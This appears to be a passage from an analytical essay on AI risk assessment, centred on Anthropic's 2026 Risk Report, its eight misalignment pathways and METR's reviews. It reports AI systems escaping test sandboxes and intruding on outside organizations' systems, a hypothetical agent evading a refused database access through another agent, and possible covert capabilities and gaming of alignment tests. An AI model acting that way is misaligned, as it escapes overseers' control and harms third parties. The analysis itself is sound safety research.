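The bets pass $20 in the eighth period. An assessor who judged each count separately, using a 1% threshold, would not have rejected the model until the tenth. All these calculations refit the model after every count, but evidence against it still accumulated because the assessor kept the running total.

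The bets did well partly because the rival forecast resembled what happened. The assessor has to choose each bet before seeing the count, and a bet on a falling rate would have lost almost everything. An assessor who is unsure can divide the dollar among several rival forecasts. If it had been split equally among ten bets and nine had lost everything, the total would still have reached $124 by the tenth period, but only $18 after the ninth. Splitting the dollar more ways delays the alarm. In Series A, no bet on incidents could have made money before the system passed the threshold.

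## Unlisted risks in AI developers' own risk reports

An AI developer assessing whether its systems could contribute to a catastrophe usually works through a list of pathways. It then has to decide how much risk lies outside the list, which is a practical case of the catch-all problem.

The August 2026 *Risk Report* from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI systems, covers the company's systems as of July 15. The most capable was Model 2, which Anthropic uses internally and does not plan to release, followed closely by Mythos 5. Anthropic assessed three threats: misaligned AI acting on its own in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The argument about misalignment is the most formal of the three, with eight numbered claims.

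### How Anthropic divides the expected harm

Anthropic calls a computation inside an AI system misaligned if it meets two conditions. A reasonable person who fully understood the computation would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles the company has written for Claude. The computation must also be able to affect what the system does, though nobody has to be able to observe it. The risk is the total catastrophic harm to be expected from such computations, counting only harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits it into three parts:

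total risk = risk through listed pathways + risk through unlisted pathways + risk from engineered misalignment

Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system has put there on purpose, for example by tampering with training data. The other two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic lists eight pathways by which an AI system could cause such harm:

- doing safety research badly on purpose, through many small failures
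- undermining a few especially important pieces of safety research
- planting weaknesses in code for later AI systems to exploit
- poisoning the training data of later systems
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
- running without authorization inside Anthropic for a sustained period
- undermining research at other large AI developers
- undermining decisions in major governments

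Anthropic then divides the listed part further, into three types of misalignment. Misalignment is "known" if there is reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear across a broad range of situations, so that training or testing should reveal it, and "context-dependent" if it appears only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each type, the company multiplies together the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

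| Part of the risk | Anthropic's judgment | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | The cases seen so far are concerning but not catastrophic |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely, and safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe | Tests and experience with earlier systems have not revealed any |
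| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low, and safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Similar evidence, held with less confidence |
| Unlisted pathways | Low | The list of pathways is good enough |
| Engineered misalignment | Low | It is hard to do undetected, and few people would want the result |

Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the document, *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that much of this breakdown is an accounting identity, which is true by definition. It helps only if someone can estimate the terms. Still, because the equation includes the unlisted pathways, Anthropic has to defend a value for them instead of silently treating that value as zero.

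### The grounds for calling unlisted risk low

The defense is Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient". Anthropic's staff have thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and came up with the eight pathways. For each, the company believes it has a strong case that the pathway is unlikely or that safeguards would stop it before it caused a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 used essentially the same eight pathways and explained the reasoning more fully. Anthropic called the pathways "sufficiently representative", meaning that a strong case against each one would provide reasonably high assurance overall. It acknowledged many other routes to catastrophe and wrote that "we don't believe the space of such risks is deeply understood". It therefore claimed only that the eight pathways, together with others that involve similar risk factors and respond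 to the same safeguards, account for the vast majority of the risk.

This reasoning combines two arguments of different strength. One is that capable people searched for pathways and found these eight. Like other no-alternatives arguments, it is weak unless such searches rarely miss anything. Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary, but not sufficient for its role in Claim 7. The other argument is that a developer who can handle the eight listed dangers can probably handle an unlisted one. But if the developer prepared an answer to each of the eight, its success with them is little evidence about a ninth. The eight would be better evidence if, like a held-out test set, they were dangers the developer had not specifically prepared for.

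Even if Anthropic had drawn its eight pathways at random from all those that exist and established beyond doubt that each was safe, a sizable share of all pathways could still be dangerous. With a uniform prior on the share of dangerous pathways, as for the risk in Series A, the posterior mean for that share would be 10% and the 95% upper bound 28%.

The argument from shared safeguards is better. If Claude has no dangerous goals, it will not pursue them through an unlisted pathway either. In February, Anthropic counted a lack of any tendency towards misaligned action as protection against all eight pathways, rating it strong for three and moderate for the other five. It would probably protect against a ninth pathway too, much as a reactor's containment building can protect against accidents that no analyst foresaw. But it would not protect against disasters that require no misaligned goal.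 The case against the unlisted pathways would also depend on the same evidence as the case against the listed ones.

### Incidents that did not fit the list

Two disclosures in July 2026 provided a rough test of the list. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its systems had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software vulnerability and reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during security tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

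None of the eight pathways describes these events well. The closest is an AI system copying itself to outside computers, but in the incidents Anthropic disclosed, Claude intruded on other organizations' systems. The incidents still helped persuade Anthropic to raise its risk rating, although Mowshowitz notes that the company's framework does not deal directly with cybersecurity.

Anthropic could fairly reply that the list covers routes to catastrophe and that these incidents were not catastrophic. But they resemble the near misses in Series B, which matter because of what they might precede. Mowshowitz thinks the deeper problem is that Anthropic concentrates on intentional harm, when much of what went wrong at OpenAI was incidental to the systems' goals.

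The scope of the assessment had also narrowed. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". By August, according to Mowshowitz, the company explicitly excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code. This makes Claim 7 easier to defend, because the list has less to cover. But an AI system's honest mistake could still contribute to a disaster, and such mistakes now fall outside all three parts of the equation.

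Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth intrusion, which took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the system Anthropic focused on in its February report when it rated the risk of sabotage very low. The July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, but it missed a set of transcripts that included this case. Anthropic found it in August while preparing material for an outside evaluator. The record had looked free of such incidents in February, although one had already occurred, so some of the quiet periods in a series like Series A may also contain undetected incidents.

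Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude examined more closely. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first search, partly because finding the known incidents showed that the method could detect such events. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents, since all four happened in tests built by the same outside company.

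The UK government's AI Security Institute had reported unsanctioned behavior by Mythos 5 in the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had not reviewed the transcripts of that incident when it published its August assessment, and in September it was still planning to review them. The August rating therefore left out relevant evidence that the company knew existed.

### From "very low" to "low"

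Anthropic has published four ratings of the risk from misaligned action by its own systems. The first appeared in its pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (2025), and another appeared in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), between the two full reports.

| Assessment | Main systems | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
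| Alignment Risk Update, April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier systems |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The last change attracted the most attention. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that the company cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic attributed the new rating to greater uncertainty overall and added that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low.

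As in the argument-failure formula, this gives one judgment of the risk if the argument is sound and a higher one that accounts for the possibility that it is wrong. Anthropic published both, so readers could see that it had not simply assumed its argument was sound.

The size of the allowance is unclear. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, so readers have to supply their own numbers. Suppose that "very low" means a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and "low" means 1 in 1,000. Moving from "very low" to "low" would then make sense if the argument had a 1% chance of failing and the risk in that case were about 9%. If the two labels instead mean 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the same 9% would imply a 10% chance that the argument fails. Anthropic's wording fits both readings, but someone who accepted the second should trust the argument far less.

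The overall rating of "low" may not include any allowance for a flaw in the argument. The total risk can't be smaller than any of its parts, and Anthropic calls the risk from engineered misalignment low. As Mowshowitz observes, this alone makes the total at least low, so the arguments could not have supported "very low". The same is true of the unlisted pathways. Read literally, then, "low" only brings the total into line with its parts.

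Taken literally, the labels also imply that most of the unintended risk lies outside the list, since the risk is "very low" through the listed pathways and "low" through the unlisted ones. That is hard to reconcile with February's claim that the list and similar pathways cover the vast majority of it. Anthropic probably uses the labels more loosely, but then readers learn little from a change from one label to the next. Mowshowitz agrees that uncertainty about the argument would justify "low" even for someone who accepted nearly all the claims, and leans towards "medium".

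### What would change the rating

In February, Anthropic was more specific about what could overturn its conclusions. It listed 13 claims its argument depended on and gave examples of findings that would cast doubt on each. One such finding was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests an AI system's ability to carry out subtle sabotage. Another was that a new system had been trained with at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns by trial and error. A third was credible evidence that a major government using Claude was relying heavily on an AI system for high-stakes decisions.

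These triggers resemble the test statistics that a careful analyst chooses before seeing the data. At least one of them was probably met within weeks. Anthropic had said that a gain in reasoning ability equal to three months of progress at the early-2025 pace would cast doubt on its assessment. Mythos Preview was a large advance on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic published a separate assessment of it in April.

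However, the 13 claims did not include one that the list of pathways was complete enough, so the discovery of a new pathway was not among the triggers. One trigger was an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" by a system that had passed an alignment audit, but only if the action could substantially raise the risk from a listed pathway. Staff who followed the table exactly could have concluded that the assessment still held after the July intrusions. They raised the rating anyway, which seems sensible, but they made that judgment after the event.

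In August, Anthropic acknowledged that many of its claims would fail if its AI systems turned out to have strong covert capabilities, so such a finding should raise the rating. It is less clear what should lower the rating, because the company raised it out of general uncertainty, which no single result would remove. Six months without an incident would not be enough, since that can be just as likely when the danger is real.

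### One assumption behind most of the claims

Claim 1 is the assumption about covert capabilities, which Anthropic defines as the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate its systems and limit the harm they do. Anthropic considers strong covert capabilities unlikely.

If Claim 1 is false, Claims 3 through 6 are all in doubt. Claims 3 and 4, about unknown misalignment, rely on the absence of severe cases in tests and everyday use. That is poor evidence if misaligned systems could hide, since the record would look clean either way. Claims 5 and 6 are about stopping harm before it becomes catastrophic, and staff are much less likely to stop what they can't see.

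This matters because Anthropic calculates risk by multiplying factors. As an invented example, suppose there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. If it is true, there is a 1% chance that misalignment nobody knows about exists, and a 10% chance that safeguards then fail to prevent a catastrophe. If Claim 1 is false, those chances are 20% and 80%.

| Method | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that Claim 1 is true | 1% × 10% | 0.1% |
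| Average each factor separately, then multiply | 1.95% × 13.5% | 0.26% |
| Multiply within each case, then average | 95% × 0.1% + 5% × 16% | 0.9% |

Only the last method is correct. An assessor who adjusted each factor for the possibility that Claim 1 is false, but then multiplied the factors as if they were independent, would understate the risk more than threefold. Almost 90% of the correct total comes from the 5% chance that Claim 1 is false. With figures like these, evidence about Claim 1 would be more useful than almost any refinement of the other claims.

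Anthropic acknowledges this dependence. The first of the four limitations it lists is that its systems may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. The others are that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as systems get larger, that systems may recognize tests more often than the company thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. All four concern hidden or sudden changes in AI systems, not the possibility that the list of pathways is incomplete.

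The evidence for Claim 1 is that Claude performs poorly in tests that require it to reason without writing its thoughts down or to disguise its actions. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but a system with strong covert capabilities might recognize the tests and hold back, so they partly assume what they are meant to establish. The tests still have some value, because a system would have to both detect them and hide its ability convincingly to fool them, and earlier, weaker systems offer some guide to how fast such skills develop.

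Anthropic's reports before August also depended on shared assumptions. In February, the company said four kinds of evidence supported its conclusions about most pathways: its expectations before training, its alignment tests, its safeguards and its findings about capabilities. It warned that a substantial change in any of these could raise the risk substantially. In the 2025 pilot, it said its general findings about Opus 4's goals and abilities were reassuring for most pathways but not sufficient on their own. It was only "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals.

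Anthropic also asked Claude to review the August assessment and published the result. Mowshowitz reports that Claude usefully raised the concern that training might have taught Anthropic's systems to do well on its alignment tests specifically. Readers can check a criticism like this regardless of who makes it. But Claude's approval would add little on the central question, because if Claim 1 were false, Claude would be one of the least trustworthy reviewers.

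### METR's reviews

Anthropic has also used outside reviewers, chiefly METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. It has done so since the pilot, when it shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

METR's most critical finding concerns Anthropic's claim, in a different part of the February report, that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude system, automating research and development was very low in every field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, who knew the system well but worked for the same company and had seen much the same evidence. Their answers were therefore not 16 independent observations,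 a problem similar to the one the safety reviewers at CERN had.

An unsupported conclusion may still be roughly right, as METR's later work suggests. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the catastrophic risk from the systems of July 2026 was low, although those systems were considerably more capable than Opus 4.6.

METR did disagree with Anthropic on another point. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress from its pace before AI began to contribute. Anthropic judged that its systems had not reached the threshold by July, but METR considers it plausible that they had. They could disagree about something this specific only because Anthropic had said what would count as a warning. However, Anthropic had revised the threshold's wording since its previous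 report. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to follow, and expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold or get around it if a system crosses it and seems harmless.

The misalignment section received a lighter review, which METR published in October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor edits after Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

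A review on those terms can check whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence, but it is less able to reveal evidence that the company overlooked, such as the January intrusion, which came to light only because Anthropic was assembling raw transcripts to share with METR. For the November review of automated research, METR had extensive non-public data and a private version of the report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. The part of the August report with the most formal argument, which was also the only part with an explicit term for unlisted pathways, therefore received the less thorough of the two reviews.

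Outside review has also led to revisions. METR's March 2026 review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6 covers two versions, because Anthropic sent METR a revised document on March 3 and was expected to update the public one to match. The sabotage report was nearly identical to the sabotage section of the February Risk Report. METR's May 2026 page on the automated research section has both an original and an updated review, with an appendix on the differences. Keeping both versions lets readers see what the first argument lacked.

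### Comparing developers

METR also assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment focused on rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without authorization inside a developer. This is close to the sixth of Anthropic's eight pathways. Outsiders who examine several developers in the same way can notice a danger that one company has missed. But an assessment of one pathway can't show how much risk any of the four companies faces from pathways that nobody has listed.

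The events of July suggest that one developer's surprises can help another find its own. The first of Anthropic's intrusions happened at least six months before OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic already had the transcripts, but began searching them only after the disclosure gave it a reason to look.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that the wider problem is how companies state their conclusions. Cotra says they do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or refute, so discussion of auditing and verification is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the system to do well on them.

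Anthropic's August argument partly addresses this criticism. Its claims are numbered, so Mowshowitz could accept some, reject others and point out where they conflict. Cotra's objection still applies to the ratings at the end, because no observation would contradict a rating of "low" until someone defines it.

Cotra also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after the recent incidents. Like a bank supervisor who raises a capital multiplier, a developer can respond to unforeseen risk this way without quantifying it or knowing exactly what its assessment missed.

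### How the February conclusions held up

Anthropic gave four ratings in February, and by November people had found significant problems with the case for three of them. The third problem concerns chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's February rating relied partly on automatic filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on the contractor chats for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic then revised its February rating of this risk from very low to low.

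| Subject of the February rating | Rating at the time | Problem found later |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI systems | Very low but not negligible | An early version of the system had intruded on an outside organization in January without anyone noticing |
| Automated research | Very low | METR found the conclusion inadequately supported |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Filters had been off for 133 million chats, and Anthropic raised the rating |

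The fourth rating, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, was already "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

The missing filters are the clearest case of argument failure. The analysts were mistaken about which safeguards the company was using, much as the designers of Castle Bravo mistakenly left out the contribution of lithium-7. Even a perfect list of pathways would not have prevented this error. A developer therefore needs an allowance for mistakes about the pathways it has listed, as well as one for unlisted pathways.

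Four ratings from one company are too few to establish a failure rate. The three problems also differ in kind, since one was METR's criticism of an argument and the other two were facts the company had not known. None of them shows that a catastrophe was close. But together they make it hard to defend a chance of argument failure as low as 1 in 1,000, the figure Ord and colleagues considered reasonable for a mistake in a simple calculation.

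They also suggest roughly how large the correction should be. Suppose half of all "very low" ratings later turn out to deserve "low", and "low" means ten times the risk. The average risk behind a "very low" rating would then be 5.5 times what the label implies. On those figures, Anthropic's August rating of "low" was closer to the right answer than the lower rating it believed its arguments supported.

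## Adding reserves and checks to AI risk assessment

Anthropic's staff had to decide how the unexpected intrusions of July 2026 should affect the company's risk rating. A developer can make most such decisions before a release, when nobody yet knows which answer will be convenient. Engineers, statisticians and insurance researchers have published many of the methods it would need, but these methods treat omitted scenarios very differently.

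### Omitted scenarios in quantitative models

A common way to estimate AI risk is to list pathways, ask experts for a range of probabilities for each, and have a computer add up random draws from those ranges thousands of times. The result can look more precise than it is. Suppose experts put each of six pathways at 2%, give or take a percentage point. If the computer draws the six values independently, with values near 2% the most likely, 90% of the totals fall between 10.4% and 13.6%, because high draws for some pathways offset low draws for others. If a bias shared by the experts makes all six figures too high or too low together, the range widens to between 7.9% and 16.1%. Both ranges cover only the six listed pathways. A seventh of the same size would bring the total to 14%, outside the narrower range.

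*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) objects to borrowing such methods from hardware engineering. Fault trees and similar techniques work well for parts that break at random and at known rates, but software failures are systematic. They come from the design and recur whenever the same conditions do. The threshold in Series A is a failure of this kind.

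Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, combines a small reserve with a way to check the model. In one example, an AI-driven robot takes over the picking of goods in a warehouse, and nobody has a long record of its failures. Perrier starts with the record of ordinary machines and sets aside a small probability ε for extreme failures:

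F(t) = (1 − ε) × F₁(t) + ε × F₂(t)

F(t) is the probability that a pick takes no longer than t. F₁ is the distribution for ordinary machines, and F₂ is a heavy-tailed distribution, which gives huge values a small but not negligible probability. This reserve has a definite likelihood, whereas a catch-all does not.

The likelihood depends on a choice that the data may not determine. If ε is 1% and a typical extreme delay is about ten minutes, the weight of the tail still depends on a number ξ, which Perrier leaves to expert judgment.

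| Length of delay | Probability if ξ = 0.2 | Probability if ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 hour | 1 in 5,200 | 1 in 1,600 |
| More than 10 hours | 1 in 37 million | 1 in 96,000 |

The two values of ξ differ by a factor of about three for delays of over an hour, but by almost 400 for delays of over ten hours. Perrier would adjust ε and ξ as incidents occur, so a period with few incidents would shrink the reserve, even if the robot had not yet encountered the conditions that make it fail.

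Perrier proposes instead to start with the ordinary machines' distribution, refit it as data on the robot arrive, and test the fit each time. If the fit is repeatedly poor, the analyst considers a heavier-tailed distribution. The analyst therefore knows where to look for a replacement before the model fails. But the test covers one quantity, such as delay, and would miss a new kind of harm.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, try to improve the list itself. They divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. One team writes detailed scenarios, and insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Repeating this moves catastrophes out of the unimagined group. As a precedent, they cite an American terrorism insurance exercise in which insurers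 estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over part of Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the process can't eliminate uncertainty about what nobody has imagined.

If two teams write scenarios separately, a method used to count wildlife can roughly estimate how many scenarios both have missed. Suppose one team writes 20 scenarios, another writes 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's scenarios, so if it also found two-thirds of all scenarios, there are about 30. The teams have 25 between them, which leaves about five missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will think of the obvious scenarios and may share blind spots.

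### Safety cases and hazards

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British nuclear regulators have used them since 1965, and several AI developers now include them in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes the safety cases that AI alignment researchers have proposed, because most of them conclude that a system is safe to deploy when the developer cannot find a problem with it. The paper points out that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, and that testing is only one step. It recommends that developers start by identifying hazards and keep doing so until they retire the system.

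Aviation's record suggests that the list of hazards is the weak point. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The faults were in the requirements, and often in the hazard analysis behind them. In the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, a flight-control system relied on a single sensor, and the engineers had not dealt with the hazards of that sensor failing. More thorough testing against the existing requirements would not have helped.

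Bloomfield and Rushby also describe how engineers update the list of hazards. Anyone who notices a possible hazard while designing or building a system reports it to the systems engineers, who may add it to the list and then recheck the requirements. Safeguards can also create hazards, so engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must consider what happens when it fails. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of these methods in the company and government AI frameworks they examined.

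### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure combines these proposals with the statistical and banking methods described earlier. The combination is a synthesis with no track record.

1. **Forecast observable results.** Before a release, assessors write down probabilities for things that staff will be able to count afterwards, such as unauthorized actions by AI agents. This is a holdout check in which the held-back data are still in the future.
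2. **Choose test statistics aimed at comforting errors.** A comforting error makes a system look safer than it is. Useful statistics include the number of serious incidents, the number that fit no listed pathway, and the share that outsiders found before staff did. Published methods leave this choice to the analyst.
3. **Fix the consequences of failure.** The developer states what it will do if a statistic crosses its limit, even if nobody can explain why. Bank regulators already do this.
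4. **Keep the original forecast.** Staff may refit the model for everyday use, but they also add up its errors from the first release onwards, as in the cumulative checks for mild surprises.
5. **Log every surprise that fits no listed pathway.** Staff can add it to the list for the next forecast, as aviation engineers would. But they still count it as unlisted in the original comparison, since otherwise each addition would erase evidence that the list was incomplete. The log also supplies the counts for a Good-Turing estimate.
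6. **State the reserve.** The developer publishes the chance that its model is badly wrong, the risk if it is, and the results that would raise or lower that chance. The first two numbers come from the argument-failure formula. Committing to the results in advance is part of the synthesis.

### One developer, two releases

A hypothetical developer has AI agents that edit code and send messages inside the company. It wants to widen their permissions after two releases, but only if the estimated risk of a major accident is below 0.5% per release. Its listed pathways imply a risk of 0.2%. One in twenty of its past assessments turned out to be badly wrong, so it sets a 5% reserve in case this one is too, and estimates the risk at 2% in that case. The total risk is 95% × 0.2% + 5% × 2%, or 0.29%.

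The developer forecasts an average of 6 unauthorized actions per release. It expects an average of 0.6 to be serious, meaning that they get past at least one safeguard, and 0.6 to fit no listed pathway. After each release, staff compare the running totals with Poisson distributions based on these forecasts. A total with a tail probability below 1% counts as a failure. Staff check three totals in each of two reviews, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 6%.

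| Type of event | Forecast per release | First release | Second release | Tail probability of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | 6 | 8 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Serious unauthorized actions | 0.6 | 2 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Actions that fit no listed pathway | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |

No check fails at the first review. Two serious actions are more than the developer expected, but the forecast gave a probability of 0.12 to two or more. Staff log one surprise, in which an agent that had been refused access to a database got the data by asking another agent. They add this pathway to the list for the next release.

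At the second review, the total of five serious actions fails the check. If staff had replaced the forecast of 0.6 with the 2 they had just seen, the next three would have had a tail probability of 0.32 and passed the check.

The developer had also worked out how a failure would change the reserve. It estimated that these checks had a 30% chance of failing a badly wrong model and a 6% chance of failing a good one. By Bayes' rule, a failure raises the reserve from 5% to 5% × 30% ÷ (5% × 30% + 95% × 6%), or 21%. That brings the estimated risk to 0.58%, so the agents' permissions stay as they are. Passing both reviews would have lowered the reserve only to 3.8%, because these checks would miss a badly wrong model 70% of the time.

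Staff may later find an explanation, for example that agents have learned to split a forbidden task into permitted pieces. Under its rules, the developer lowers the reserve only after a model that includes this explanation has successfully forecast the next release.

### METR's 2025 trend against later measurements

A published forecast of AI progress can be checked in this way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software and research tasks and tested 13 AI systems on 170 tasks. They estimated each system's time horizon, meaning how long skilled people take on tasks that the system completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about 50 minutes, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

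Rounding the starting point up to one hour, the trend for November 2026, 20 months later, is

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7.2 hours

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that month that public systems had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, nearly four times the forecast. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling about every 4.2 months. On the old trend, the horizon would have reached 27 hours around the end of 2027.

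Earlier measurements pointed the same way. A post in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's figures for two versions of Claude.

| Date | Horizon on the 2025 trend | Best measured horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (GPT-5) | 1.6 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.4 |
| January 2026 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.7 hours | about 5 hours | 1.9 |
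| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3.0 hours | about 12 hours | 4.0 |
| November 2026 | 7.2 hours | up to 27 hours | 3.7 |

How surprising this is depends on the uncertainty in the forecast. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that the horizon would reach one working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If that whole range reflects uncertainty about the growth rate, its early end implies a doubling time of about six months and a horizon of roughly 9 hours by November 2026. The measured figure was three times that. Kwa and colleagues had warned, however, that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

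The comparison is difficult mainly because the tasks changed. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. A system's horizon depends on the tasks, so part of the jump from 7 hours to 27 could come from the new set. Testing the March 2025 systems on the new tasks would show how much. If those systems had a two-hour horizon on the new set, for example, the trend would have implied about 14 hours by November 2026, and half the discrepancy would disappear.

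METR had to change the tasks because the old ones could no longer distinguish between strong systems. In METR's method, the probability that a system with horizon h completes a task of length t is

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^β]

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the length at which systems succeed 80% of the time was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that value, a system with a 27-hour horizon would complete 74% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 100-hour horizon would complete 90%. On 20 such tasks, that is about 15 successes against 18, a difference that chance could easily produce. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 rested on only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

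By June, METR (2026) could not use 38 of its hardest software tasks to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. New tasks are expensive because someone has to time people doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

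The calculations have weaknesses too. According to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), METR's program fitted the wrong kind of regression until March 2026, a year after the first results came out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves nearly 12, well above the forecast. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could affect it.

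*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI systems have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones, but that difficulty rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Someone who had known this in March 2025 might have expected the trend to slow down, but it sped up.

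A constant seven-month doubling time fails this check even before the November change of tasks, because the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was already above the trend. The change makes it hard to say how wrong the trend was, but the error is large for planning either way. On the 2025 trend, a developer that wanted a safeguard ready by the time AI systems could do 40-hour tasks would have expected to need it in spring 2028. Starting from 27 hours, with the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues now report, the developer would expect to need it in January 2027.

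### Scoring alarmed and reassuring forecasts

A committee that tests only reassuring forecasts can only become more worried, so it should test alarming ones the same way. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. By August the scenario looked too fast. A commenter in tdo's thread noted that it required a score of 85% on SWE-bench, a programming test, by the end of that month, when the best systems were at 75%. Another commenter read the scenario's curve as implying a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes.

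Cotra's forecasts erred in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

| Forecast | Prediction | Later result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues' trend, March 2025 | 7 hours by November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | Too low |
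| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | 75% in August | Too high |
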